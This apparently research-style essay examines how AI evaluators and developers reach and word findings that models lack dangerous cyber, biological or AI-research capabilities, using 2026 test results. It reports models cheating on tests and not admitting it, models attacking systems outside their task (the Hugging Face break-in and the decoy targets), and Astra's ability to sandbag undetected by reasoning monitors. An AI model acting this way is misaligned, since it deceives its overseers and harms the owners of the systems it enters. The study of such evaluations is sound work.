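Developers also change their models. In May 2026, about a month after the first tests, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Anthropic had given this version to its partners. The result does not prove that the April version could have completed "Cooling Tower", but anyone who still believed in mid-May that Mythos Preview couldn't complete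 it was wrong about the version partners were using.

A finding can also become outdated when someone else releases a more capable model. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker whose model is stuck at one stage of an attack may therefore soon be able to download another that can complete that stage.

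Developers can allow for improvement with a safety margin, requiring stronger protections at a score below the one they consider dangerous. They can also set an expiry date for a finding, after which they must test again. How long a finding stays valid depends on how quickly improvements use up the margin.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. AISI has found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling in this example adds about 5.4 points. Suppose that 30% is the dangerous level and that the price of tokens halves every six months. An attacker who can afford 2 million tokens per attempt today will be able to afford 50 million in about 28 months. If better scaffolding adds 10 points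 in the meantime, cheaper tokens need to add only the other 15, and the attacker will reach 30% in about 17 months. The developer should therefore test again well before then.

The developer could avoid forecasting part of this by testing now with the budget that attackers are likely to have when the finding expires. Nobody can test with tools that don't exist yet, so the developer has to judge how much margin to leave for them. An expiry date is also much less useful for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a new test shows that it has become dangerous.

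### Tests that overstate ability

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. One cause is contamination, where a model repeats a solution from its training data. Contamination is most likely with public puzzles, because people post solutions to them online. This is a good reason to keep some tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do.

Tasks may also be easier than real attacks. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and do not penalize agents for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success on "The Last Ones" that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

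Easy tasks also stop being informative about the strongest models. In Constantin (2026), *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that the company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Even AISI's private set of narrow tasks has this problem. AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed the longest tasks, which would take a person up to 12 hours, almost every time with only 2.5 million tokens. High scores on such tasks show neither that a model could break into a defended network nor where its abilities end.

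Finally, an agent may cheat by exploiting a weakness in the test instead of doing the task. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

Testers have to decide how to count those runs. Suppose GPT-5.4 had properly solved the task in 204 of the other 408 runs. Its success rate would be 57% if the testers counted cheating as success, 43% if they counted it as failure, and 50% if they left those runs out. Leaving them out seems fairest, since a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it could have done the task properly. But if agents cheat mostly on tasks they can't solve, this makes the model look too capable. Counting them as failures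 can make it look less capable than it is, because a model that could have solved the task may have found cheating easier. Testers who want to support a negative finding would do better to fix the weakness and run the task again.

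## What models did when no attack route was prescribed

Testers who take a task from an attack catalogue usually expect the model to solve it in a particular way, so they learn little about methods they have not thought of. In 2026, several evaluators instead gave models a goal and let them work out how to reach it. Their results help show how well performance on known attacks predicts what a model can do when nobody supplies the method.

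### Real software with no planted flaw

FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges from the security company Irregular, gives a model a security goal to reach on current software or hardware. Irregular checks whether the model reached the goal but does not plant a flaw or plan an attack route. Some challenges may require the model to find a previously unknown flaw, while in others it can exploit a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

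Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Irregular also ran both models on two of its more structured tests: CyScenarioBench, which has ten long scenarios, and the Atomic suite, which has 22 narrow tasks in three areas.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
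| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how difficult it predicted they would be. Neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, but otherwise the predictions were a poor guide to performance. Sol did no worse on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. This is evidence against the idea that a developer can test the easiest attacks and infer the rest. Sol solved about one in six Hard challenges, whereas a developer who had seen it fail 86% of the Easy ones would have expected it to solve almost none.

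Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. Irregular describes three of them in general terms while it reports them to the people who can fix them. A flaw in a widely used database system let an attacker run code on the server, and one in a common browser let code run inside the browser. The third, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. For the browser test, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, a barrier that keeps code from a web page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker would normally need a second flaw to get past it.

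### How much of the Atomic result is saturation

The two models look much closer on the Atomic suite than on FrontierCyber. In two of the three areas, Sol scored 94% and 85% and Astra scored 100%, so Astra could not have led by more than 6 and 15 percentage points. Saturation explains these small gaps, since a test can't separate good models from better ones when scores are too near the maximum. Harder tasks of the same kind might have shown a much larger difference.

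In evasion, which means avoiding detection, both models failed about half the time, so Astra had plenty of room to improve on the other model but hardly did. Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two tasks it never solved must both involve evasion. Astra may lack a skill they require, or the tasks may have faults like those AISI found when it reviewed agents' transcripts.

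A saturated test is a particular problem if a developer argues that a new model is safe because it scores about the same as an old one. Astra beat Sol by 6, 15 and 1 points in the three areas of the Atomic suite, which could look like a minor update, but it solved two and a half times as many of the open challenges as Sol.

### A network with no planted route

Unlike AISI's earlier simulated networks, such as "The Last Ones", its newest, Zero Energy, has no weak route that staff put there for models to find. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wanted to see whether a model could find and exploit a route by itself, as it explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the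 design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three models tested, completed the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 runs that finished; a fault in the testing infrastructure cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

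The calculation behind the rule of three can also give a lower limit on a model's success rate when every run succeeds. If a model succeeds 12 times out of 12, the limit is the value of p at which p¹² = 0.05, or about 78%. That is a strong result from a dozen runs, but it applies only to this network and this set-up.

Constantin gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. If AISI had stopped every run after 40 hours, it would have recorded at least 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes as failures.

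The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's description of this as "original and experimental security research". The models had clearly improved, since Sol failed on the same network, but the range had also changed. A model could finish the older ranges by finding the route AISI had planted, so it had little reason to do research there, and AISI could have learned little about whether it was able to.

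### Limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested had, and it vets people who want broader access for security work.

The network also had no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, only automated security controls. The runs therefore do not show whether the models could have avoided detection, kept their access or done damage on a live network. This gap is serious because evasion is the one area where GPT-6 Astra failed about half the time in Irregular's tests.

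A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is mainly evidence of what the models can do once inside, and much weaker evidence of whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

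The models also had no internet access, so they could not download tools. The range's network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker would have less to search but also fewer weak points to find and no employees to deceive. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do.

If Sol had the same head start and faced no defenders when it failed, it would probably have done no better in a stricter test with the same time and tools. But AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

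### Unknown flaws in a test of known ones

OpenAI's own testing of GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench produced a discovery that the task had not called for. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), ExploitBench measures whether a model can write a complete exploit for a flaw that testers give it.

OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, while working on this set, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them as part of an exploit. A score for the 20 flaws that the testers had chosen for the model to exploit could not have included these two. They were noticed because someone looked at how the model had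 reached its result.

Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. noze argues that the perfect score on the original benchmark shows only that models have exhausted it. That is fair, but memorisation may not explain the whole fall from 100% to 39%, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

An open goal can also lead a model to attack something outside the task, as happened when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI recreated that situation by giving models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and placing decoy targets in the surrounding systems. With its safeguards off, Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is evidence about its tendencies, not its abilities, because other tests had already shown it was better than Sol at breaking into software.

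Experts led assessments of Astra against a browser and an operating system, both with strong protections. Astra built a complete browser attack that got past the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

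Irregular, by contrast, concluded that the abilities it had seen in Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both conclusions may be true, because "fully hardened" could describe a stricter standard than the one OpenAI's experts used. The two groups also worked differently, and expert guidance may have helped the model. But a developer who had only Irregular's result could easily have written that Astra could not compromise a well-protected browser, although OpenAI's experts showed that it could.

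### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that relies on the same algorithm, however well it is written. Fixing them usually means moving to another algorithm, rather than correcting the code in one product as with an ordinary software flaw. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards, based on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027.

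A tester working through ATT&CK would find techniques for intercepting network traffic and developing exploits, but probably nothing that would prompt them to give a model a research problem in mathematics. A model could fail at every listed technique and still be good at such problems, because solving them does not require operating a terminal, moving through a network or avoiding alarms. The companies made the discovery because they test their models' cryptographic abilities directly. Evaluators can therefore look beyond the catalogue, but only at subjects somebody has thought to test.

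The announcement omits most of what an evaluator would want to know. Anthropic and OpenAI name no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, how much of the work the models did rather than the researchers, or what it would cost to exploit the results. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from the announcement whether someone without a cryptographer's training could have obtained the same results from the same models.

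Official descriptions of the danger also differ. In a notice it issued alone, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In a joint statement with two other federal bodies the same day, it found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, and that the companies did not say whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures.

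This secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use the details before everyone has switched. But it also prevents other developers from using the discovery as a test. A company that wanted to claim its model could not find these weaknesses would not know what to ask the model to look for.

### What attackers have done with AI

So far, attackers using AI seem to have had little need for new methods. Even the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 relied on techniques already listed in ATT&CK.

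Models have behaved in much the same way when they reached real systems by accident, as models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

Officials described the situation similarly in November. The head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned that Britain could soon face an unprecedented number of incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He was concerned that AI makes it possible to find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Many attackers were using software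 designed for red teams, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

This is a good argument for testing models on familiar attacks. If most of the damage over the next year comes from old methods used faster and more often, testing those methods covers most of the danger. A developer who concentrated on exotic attacks could miss that a model makes ordinary ones far easier to carry out.

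But the record reflects attackers' needs more than models' abilities. An attacker who can get into a company's systems through a known flaw that hasn't been fixed has no reason to pay for research into a new one. The attackers the NCSC describes also often use cheap open models, which are less capable than the best closed ones. The record is therefore weak evidence that a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra could not produce a new method for an attacker who needed one and had bypassed its safeguards.

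### How the NCSC's assessment changed

In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". The NCSC thought advanced attacks were unlikely to be automated from start to finish before 2027 and that skilled people would still be needed. It expected only the most capable states to be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

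On December 1, 2026, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice. The agency now considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that don't meet basic security standards. It expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027, and says a cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

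The attacks recorded so far largely fit the 2025 prediction about methods. The prediction about automation looks much weaker, because two models have now carried out a long attack on a protected network without human help. That doesn't strictly refute it, since "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on the scale British intelligence analysts use, and the attack took place in a simulation with no defenders, where the models had a head start. The NCSC cautions that the result does not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks, but they would still have to respond in time.

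The NCSC predicted no novel threat vectors, but in the same assessment it said that "technical surprise is likely" and expected AI to help skilled attackers discover zero-days. These predictions are consistent because an attack can exploit a new vulnerability with a familiar method. Someone who read only the prediction about methods could have concluded in 2025 that catalogue tests would remain sufficient.

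### New flaws, new combinations and new techniques

A previously unreported flaw in a particular system may still belong to a very old category. The database and browser flaws that Astra found for Irregular both involved memory corruption, in which a program is tricked into writing data where it should not. Attackers have exploited such errors since at least the Morris worm of 1988, and an attack catalogue already has entries for exploiting flaws in servers and browsers. The discovery of a zero-day, a flaw unknown to defenders, is therefore not evidence by itself that a catalogue lacks a technique.

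A new combination puts flaws or methods together in a sequence that nobody had used before. Astra combined several flaws to take control of an operating system. Each step served a familiar purpose, and the hard part was finding steps that fitted together. The routes through Zero Energy were at least new to AISI's staff, who had not planned any. Research and experiments can also lead to a familiar method, so the models' use of them does not show that they invented a technique.

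A new technique is a general method that no existing entry describes. This is the hardest kind of novelty to confirm, because it depends on how broad the entries are. MITRE treats SQL injection as a detail of a wider technique, and when entries are that broad, very little counts as new. The espionage campaign could count either as old techniques in an efficient sequence or as a new technique in which a model chooses each step itself.

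The cryptographic weaknesses are the best candidate for a new technique among the 2026 results, but they may be new flaws that the researchers found with standard mathematical methods. Nobody outside the companies can tell which until someone publishes the details.

A developer who promises that a model cannot carry out novel attacks should say whether "novel" means new flaws, new combinations or new techniques. Evidence from 2026 refutes the promise for new flaws in the case of GPT-6 Astra, and for new combinations too. It is still unclear whether any model has produced a new attack technique.

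### When known attacks are a guide to unknown ones

A model's failure on known attacks is most informative when an unknown attack would require the same skill. For example, to exploit a new flaw, a model has to find it and then write an exploit. A model that can't write an exploit for a flaw testers give it probably can't exploit one it also has to find. If Astra had scored near zero on ExploitBench, OpenAI would have had reasonable evidence that the model could not exploit new flaws in V8 either. That evidence would not have covered every kind of flaw. The text-message flaw concerned permissions rather than memory, so a model that was very bad at attacking browser engines might still have found it.

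This inference holds only when a model fails. A high score on given flaws does not show that a model can find new ones, because the testers found those flaws for it.

Contamination also makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is less of a problem for a negative finding than for a positive one. A model that fails on published attacks anyway will probably do no better on attacks it has never seen. Published attacks can therefore still show that a model is weak, although they are a poor way to measure how strong it is.

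Developers could also use older models to test whether a low score on known attacks predicts failure on open challenges. Suppose a developer gives the FrontierCyber challenges, with a generous budget, to eight models that scored below 20% on a set of known attacks. If none solves any, that is some evidence that the prediction holds. But with only eight models, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of low-scoring models that would be exceptions is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. The eight would also have to resemble the new model. Irregular's comparison of Astra and Sol is far too small, and neither model had a low score on the Atomic suite except in evasion.

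Known attacks are a misleading guide when a model can complete or fail them whether or not it has the skill that the unknown attack requires. In AISI's older ranges, a model could complete the planted routes by recognising a weakness, without running an experiment. Evasion tasks mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that fails them by setting off alarms may still do great harm to an organisation where nobody is watching the alarms.

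A new technique is the hardest case because nobody can list the skills it will require, so testers can't check whether their tasks include them. Open-ended tests help because a model can show a skill the testers didn't think to ask for, as Astra did when it found two unknown flaws during a test of known ones. But somebody still has to choose the goals. A model could fail all 226 FrontierCyber challenges and still be able to find a weakness in an encryption algorithm, because attacking the mathematics of encryption requires different knowledge from breaking into software.

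## How negative findings are reached and worded in practice

Developers have to decide how to protect a model even when their tests leave some doubt about its capabilities. They may say that the model is below a capability threshold, that it is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, or that they cannot rule out that it has. The same test results can support more than one of these statements, but the choice affects which protections developers apply.

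### Three ways to describe the same evidence

The evaluator in the earlier example began with a 30% chance that a model had a capability. The chance was still 26% after the model failed weak tests, and 4% after it failed strong tests. At 26%, the evaluator could truthfully write either "unlikely to have crossed the threshold" or "cannot rule it out". At 4%, many evaluators would write that the model is below the threshold, although "cannot rule it out" would still be true.

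| Wording | What it claims | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| "Is below the threshold" | The model lacks the capability at this level | Only the protections for lower thresholds |
| "Is unlikely to have crossed it" | The chance is small, but worth mentioning | No fixed response |
| "Cannot rule it out" | The evidence of absence is too weak | Protections as if the model had crossed it |

A developer can reasonably apply stronger protections than the wording suggests. Suppose a model above the threshold would cause harm that protections would prevent. If there is a 4% chance that the model is above the threshold, the protections are justified when the harm is more than 25 times their cost (1 ÷ 0.04 = 25). At 26%, the harm only has to be about four times their cost.

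Weak tests also lead to fewer protections if a developer adds protections only after tests reveal a capability, but to more if it adds them unless tests rule the capability out. The second default gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. Under the rules quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

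On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

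The "cannot rule it out" finding had much the same immediate effect as a finding that Astra was dangerous. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI tightened network access and protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

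On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The evidence included the new flaws and the complete browser attack described earlier. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, although some of the pauses in training were a response to the Hugging Face break-in.

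OpenAI launched the model on September 3 despite the finding, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. The case for safety now rested on the safeguards and the model's good behaviour, and no longer on the model lacking the dangerous capability.

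### The clause about novel strategies

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if, told only what to achieve, it can work out "novel strategies" for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish.

What OpenAI described on September 1 mainly concerns the zero-day condition. One condition is enough for a positive finding, so OpenAI did not have to decide whether Astra could devise novel strategies. A negative finding is harder because the developer has to show that the model meets neither condition. The next time OpenAI wants to call a strong model below Critical, it will need evidence about novel strategies.

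Tests of known techniques cannot supply that evidence on their own. If testers tell a model which technique to use, a success shows only that the model can execute the strategy, not that it could have devised it. Failures are more informative, but models stop failing these tests as they improve, so developers lose this source of evidence when they need it.

METR quotes OpenAI's general description of Critical as covering a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A catalogue compiled from past incidents can't include such a threat. To test for the capability directly, evaluators would have to give the model a goal and a well-defended target, let it choose its own method, and then judge whether its strategy was new. The definition doesn't specify whether new flaws or new combinations of old methods would count, so two evaluators could disagree about whether the same attack qualified.

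Astra's release raised a further problem for future negative findings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it told the model to evade, so this is evidence that the model can do it, not that it tends to. The problem did not affect Astra's own cyber finding, because Astra did well on the tests. But if a similar model did badly, OpenAI could not rely on those monitors alone to show that the model had tried.

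### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Anthropic's findings on biological and chemical weapons show that both the wording and the threshold can change. In 2025 its Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers trials with people, expert testing and automated tasks. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave this kind of help and, as with Astra, that doubt was enough to trigger stricter protections, so it released the model under a set called ASL-3.

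Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models, alongside a system card for each new one. Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed this way. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but had to rely on judgement because the model had saturated many of the tests.

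The policy now has two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training, and CB-2 concerns the development of novel ones. Anthropic has also reworded CB-2, and calls the change a clarification. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

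The two wordings could give different results for the same model. A model might save an expert team months of work, and so help it a great deal, without being able to replace its best scientist. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, that might have been enough to put the model over the threshold.

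*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections for Mythos 5 in response to both thresholds, although it said the model had crossed only one. The article proposes official warning levels between the thresholds, based on which bottlenecks in making a weapon a model has reduced. Outsiders could then see in advance what a partial result should trigger. At present they can only infer this from what Anthropic does.

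Anthropic again reported that Mythos 5.1 "falls short" of CB-2, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence for the latest finding. Participants used the model on demanding research projects, one of which concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders then scored their reports:

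- No report on any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the other project, 14 of 16 said so.
- The model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

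The low feasibility scores and poor judgement support the finding, since a model with these faults could hardly replace a leading specialist. But the teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Better tools might have raised the scores. The time saved had also nearly doubled since Opus 5.5.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but asks what score would have counted as crossing it and doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. The question about the score matters because of Herley's recommendation for security claims. If nobody states in advance which result would refute a finding, each new model can score a little higher and still count as below the threshold.

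### Outside reviews

Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that finding. It depended heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons.

The reviewers also suspected that one automated test had not brought out the model's best performance. In this test, people and models analysed RNA sequences and designed new ones. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50 at the public price. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and they asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how the score changed with it. They also found no sign that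 anyone outside the company had checked the finding before release.

Anthropic's findings on autonomy have had more outside scrutiny. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

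METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several weaknesses in the survey. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would therefore have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%. Employees also read in the survey's introduction that Anthropic would use their answers to help rule out the capability, which may have encouraged lower answers.

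Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

METR also questioned whether the conclusion followed from the survey. Even if a model can't replace researchers entirely, it might run all their experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. AI progress could then speed up enormously without full automation. This is the same kind of gap as a skipped stage in an attack chain, because the harm doesn't require the ability Anthropic tested for.

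Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The record of use is fairly strong evidence, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model does not have it yet.

By autumn, the evidence was much closer to Anthropic's current threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses this threshold if overall progress is at least twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR studied this at Anthropic with unusually deep access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated progress was about twice as fast as between March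 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

The threshold falls well inside that range. The two comparisons use slightly different starting periods, but if they are close, "cannot rule it out" is plainly true and "is below the threshold" is very hard to defend. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it had already done so. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold.

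Readers cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Faster reviews start with less evidence. METR (2026) had ten working days with Mythos 5.1 for its check before release and ran only a few tests itself. It relied mainly on what Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

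### Google's levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. METR quotes one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind has to estimate expected harm, which can't be observed in a test, from how many attackers there are, how much the model helps them and how much damage they would do. Two evaluators with the same test scores could therefore reach different findings.

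In 2025 Google and other developers warned that they could not rule out dangerous biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. Google argued more firmly that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, but Barrett and other reviewers questioned that claim.

### Comparison with another model

Some arguments for a negative finding do not need a list of attacks. The simplest is that a new model is no more capable than one the developer has already cleared. Anthropic often uses this argument. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automated AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. It also argued that Claude Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to those of Mythos 5.

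Anthropic (2026) gives similar reasons for two later models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on an index that combines many tests, just below Opus 5.5 at 169.12. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, did worse than Opus 5 on most tests, so Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the model's biological and chemical abilities, without the experts and participants it uses for its strongest models.

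Comparing a new model with an older one saves a lot of work, and it covers attacks that nobody has thought of. If the new model is weaker in every relevant way, it can't carry out an attack that the old one couldn't. If people have used the old model widely without serious harm, that experience also counts in the new model's favour.

The weak point is the phrase "in every relevant way". Haiku 5.5 beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of a test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic did not think this changed the result, because Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. But it shows that a model can be weaker overall and still be better at a specific task. A single index hides such exceptions because it averages across skills.

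The comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier finding. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that the old model lacks a capability, and 95% confident that if the old model lacks it, the new one does too. This argument justifies at least 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, confidence in the new finding, and without other evidence the developer has little reason to go much higher. If the developer clears four models by comparison with the same older model, an error about that model may make all four findings wrong.

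If the old model caused no harm because filters blocked dangerous requests, its record doesn't show what either model could do without them. The comparison also works only for capability because, as Anthropic acknowledges, a less capable model can still behave in ways its developer did not intend.

### General measures of ability

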